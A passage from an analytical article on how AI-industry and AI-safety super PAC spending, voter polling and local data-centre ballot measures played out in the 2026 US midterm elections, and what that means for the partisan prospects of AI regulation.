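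| Montana's 1st district | Leading the Future: $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost | 5.8 |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future: $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $0.6 million against her | Lost | 3.3 |

All of these margins are too large for the AI money to explain. Even an extreme lead in television advertising moves the margin by only about two points, and the spending here was usually far too small to buy such a lead.

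Florida's 25th is the only race in the table where the two networks backed opposing candidates in the general election. Public First spent three times as much as the other network, and its candidate lost. The loss is weak evidence against its methods, because the candidate was a Republican challenging a sitting Democrat in a Democratic year.

The industry committed more money to South Carolina's race than to any other competitive general election, though estimates range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million and White says part of it was spent on Graham's primary runoff. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews made the donors' issue part of her attack, which Tom Steyer's group had not done in Colorado in 2014. The attack may have helped Andrews, but Democrats were winning difficult races all over the country.

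### Eleven targets, eleven defeats

Guardrails Alliance campaigned against five candidates in the general election, and all five lost. Tomorrow Together, a similar group whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, targeted six candidates, who also all lost. Carson responded for Public First, "We showed our might."

The perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican who lost to Brown in Ohio, so he is counted twice among the eleven defeats. Nine of the ten politicians defeated were Republicans running in a Democratic wave. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

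A national swing to the Democrats cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. White still considered the race too close to call the day after the election, so a modest campaign could have decided it.

The attacks on Gomez also drew criticism. Some Democrats warned that the group's willingness to oppose members of their party could help elect Republicans less interested in regulating AI. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Gomez's record on AI safeguards.

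Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the election would test whether candidates who took the industry's money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people clearly saw the money as a central reason. If members of Congress now believe that Graham lost her seat because of AI money, they may refuse such money even if that belief is false.

### What voters were angry about

Many voters were concerned about AI in 2026. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of people had fears or concerns about its growth (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). In NBC's exit poll, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

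That figure does not show that 56% chose a candidate because of AI, since people can name many major factors, as they did when pollsters asked about gun policy in 2018. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, which are a separate issue for lawmakers.

Local votes provide stronger evidence, because people were deciding on data centres directly. Communities in ten states voted on 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and rejected the industry's position everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. That result is too consistent to dismiss, although voters in places that were already fighting over a data centre may have been unusually hostile.

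Voters can oppose data centres without supporting AI safety law. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of people opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. Blocking a data centre doesn't require any company to test its models or report accidents, and the company can build elsewhere. A voter who worries about electricity bills might be satisfied by a law that makes AI companies pay for their own power.

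The two causes could even conflict. Anthropic, Public First Action's best-known donor, needs data centres as much as its rivals do. A politician who wants to ban new ones is a natural ally for Guardrails Alliance, but an awkward one for a network with so many donors from an AI company.

Data centres may still have helped safety advocates. They made AI a local and visible issue, which the risk of a future catastrophe is not, and made politicians less eager to be seen with the industry. Climate campaigners had no comparable advantage in 2014. The benefit will depend on whether candidates who criticised data centres during the campaign also support rules on AI models when companies lobby against them.

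*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats. That is plausible, particularly where a data centre had been proposed. But Democrats also did well in races where AI was hardly an issue, and Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### The Republican problem

Leading the Future pointed out before the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but most AI legislation will still face the filibuster and Trump's veto, as a background-check bill would. Trump's allies have been attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism.

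Public First had prepared for this by running separate super PACs for each party. In July it also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The election removed several of the Republicans it had hoped to work with. Ricketts remains an ally, but he owes the safety donors little, because Public First's $263,000 was tiny compared with the $13.5 million that Fairshake spent against his opponent.

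At least one Republican has supported AI regulation against the administration's wishes and still won. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, won his June contest for the state Senate after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned openly against AI super PACs. This was one state race in Utah, so it is not much evidence about Congress.

Guardrails Alliance is taking a different approach. Thomas argues that Republican leaders are on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should take up the issue boldly. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, Rouhandeh reports. He also scored members of Congress on data centres, from one (most sceptical) to five (most supportive). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

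If AI becomes a partisan issue, safety advocates could win strong laws in Democratic states and still fail in Congress, as gun-control groups have for much of the past decade. Public First is seeking allies in both parties, while Guardrails Alliance urges Democrats to take the lead. Each could make the other's work harder. A Republican senator has less reason to help one group write a bill if another is likely to spend millions against him.

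The members elected in November have not yet taken office, so no federal law can be credited to them. Leading the Future says it is already planning for 2028.
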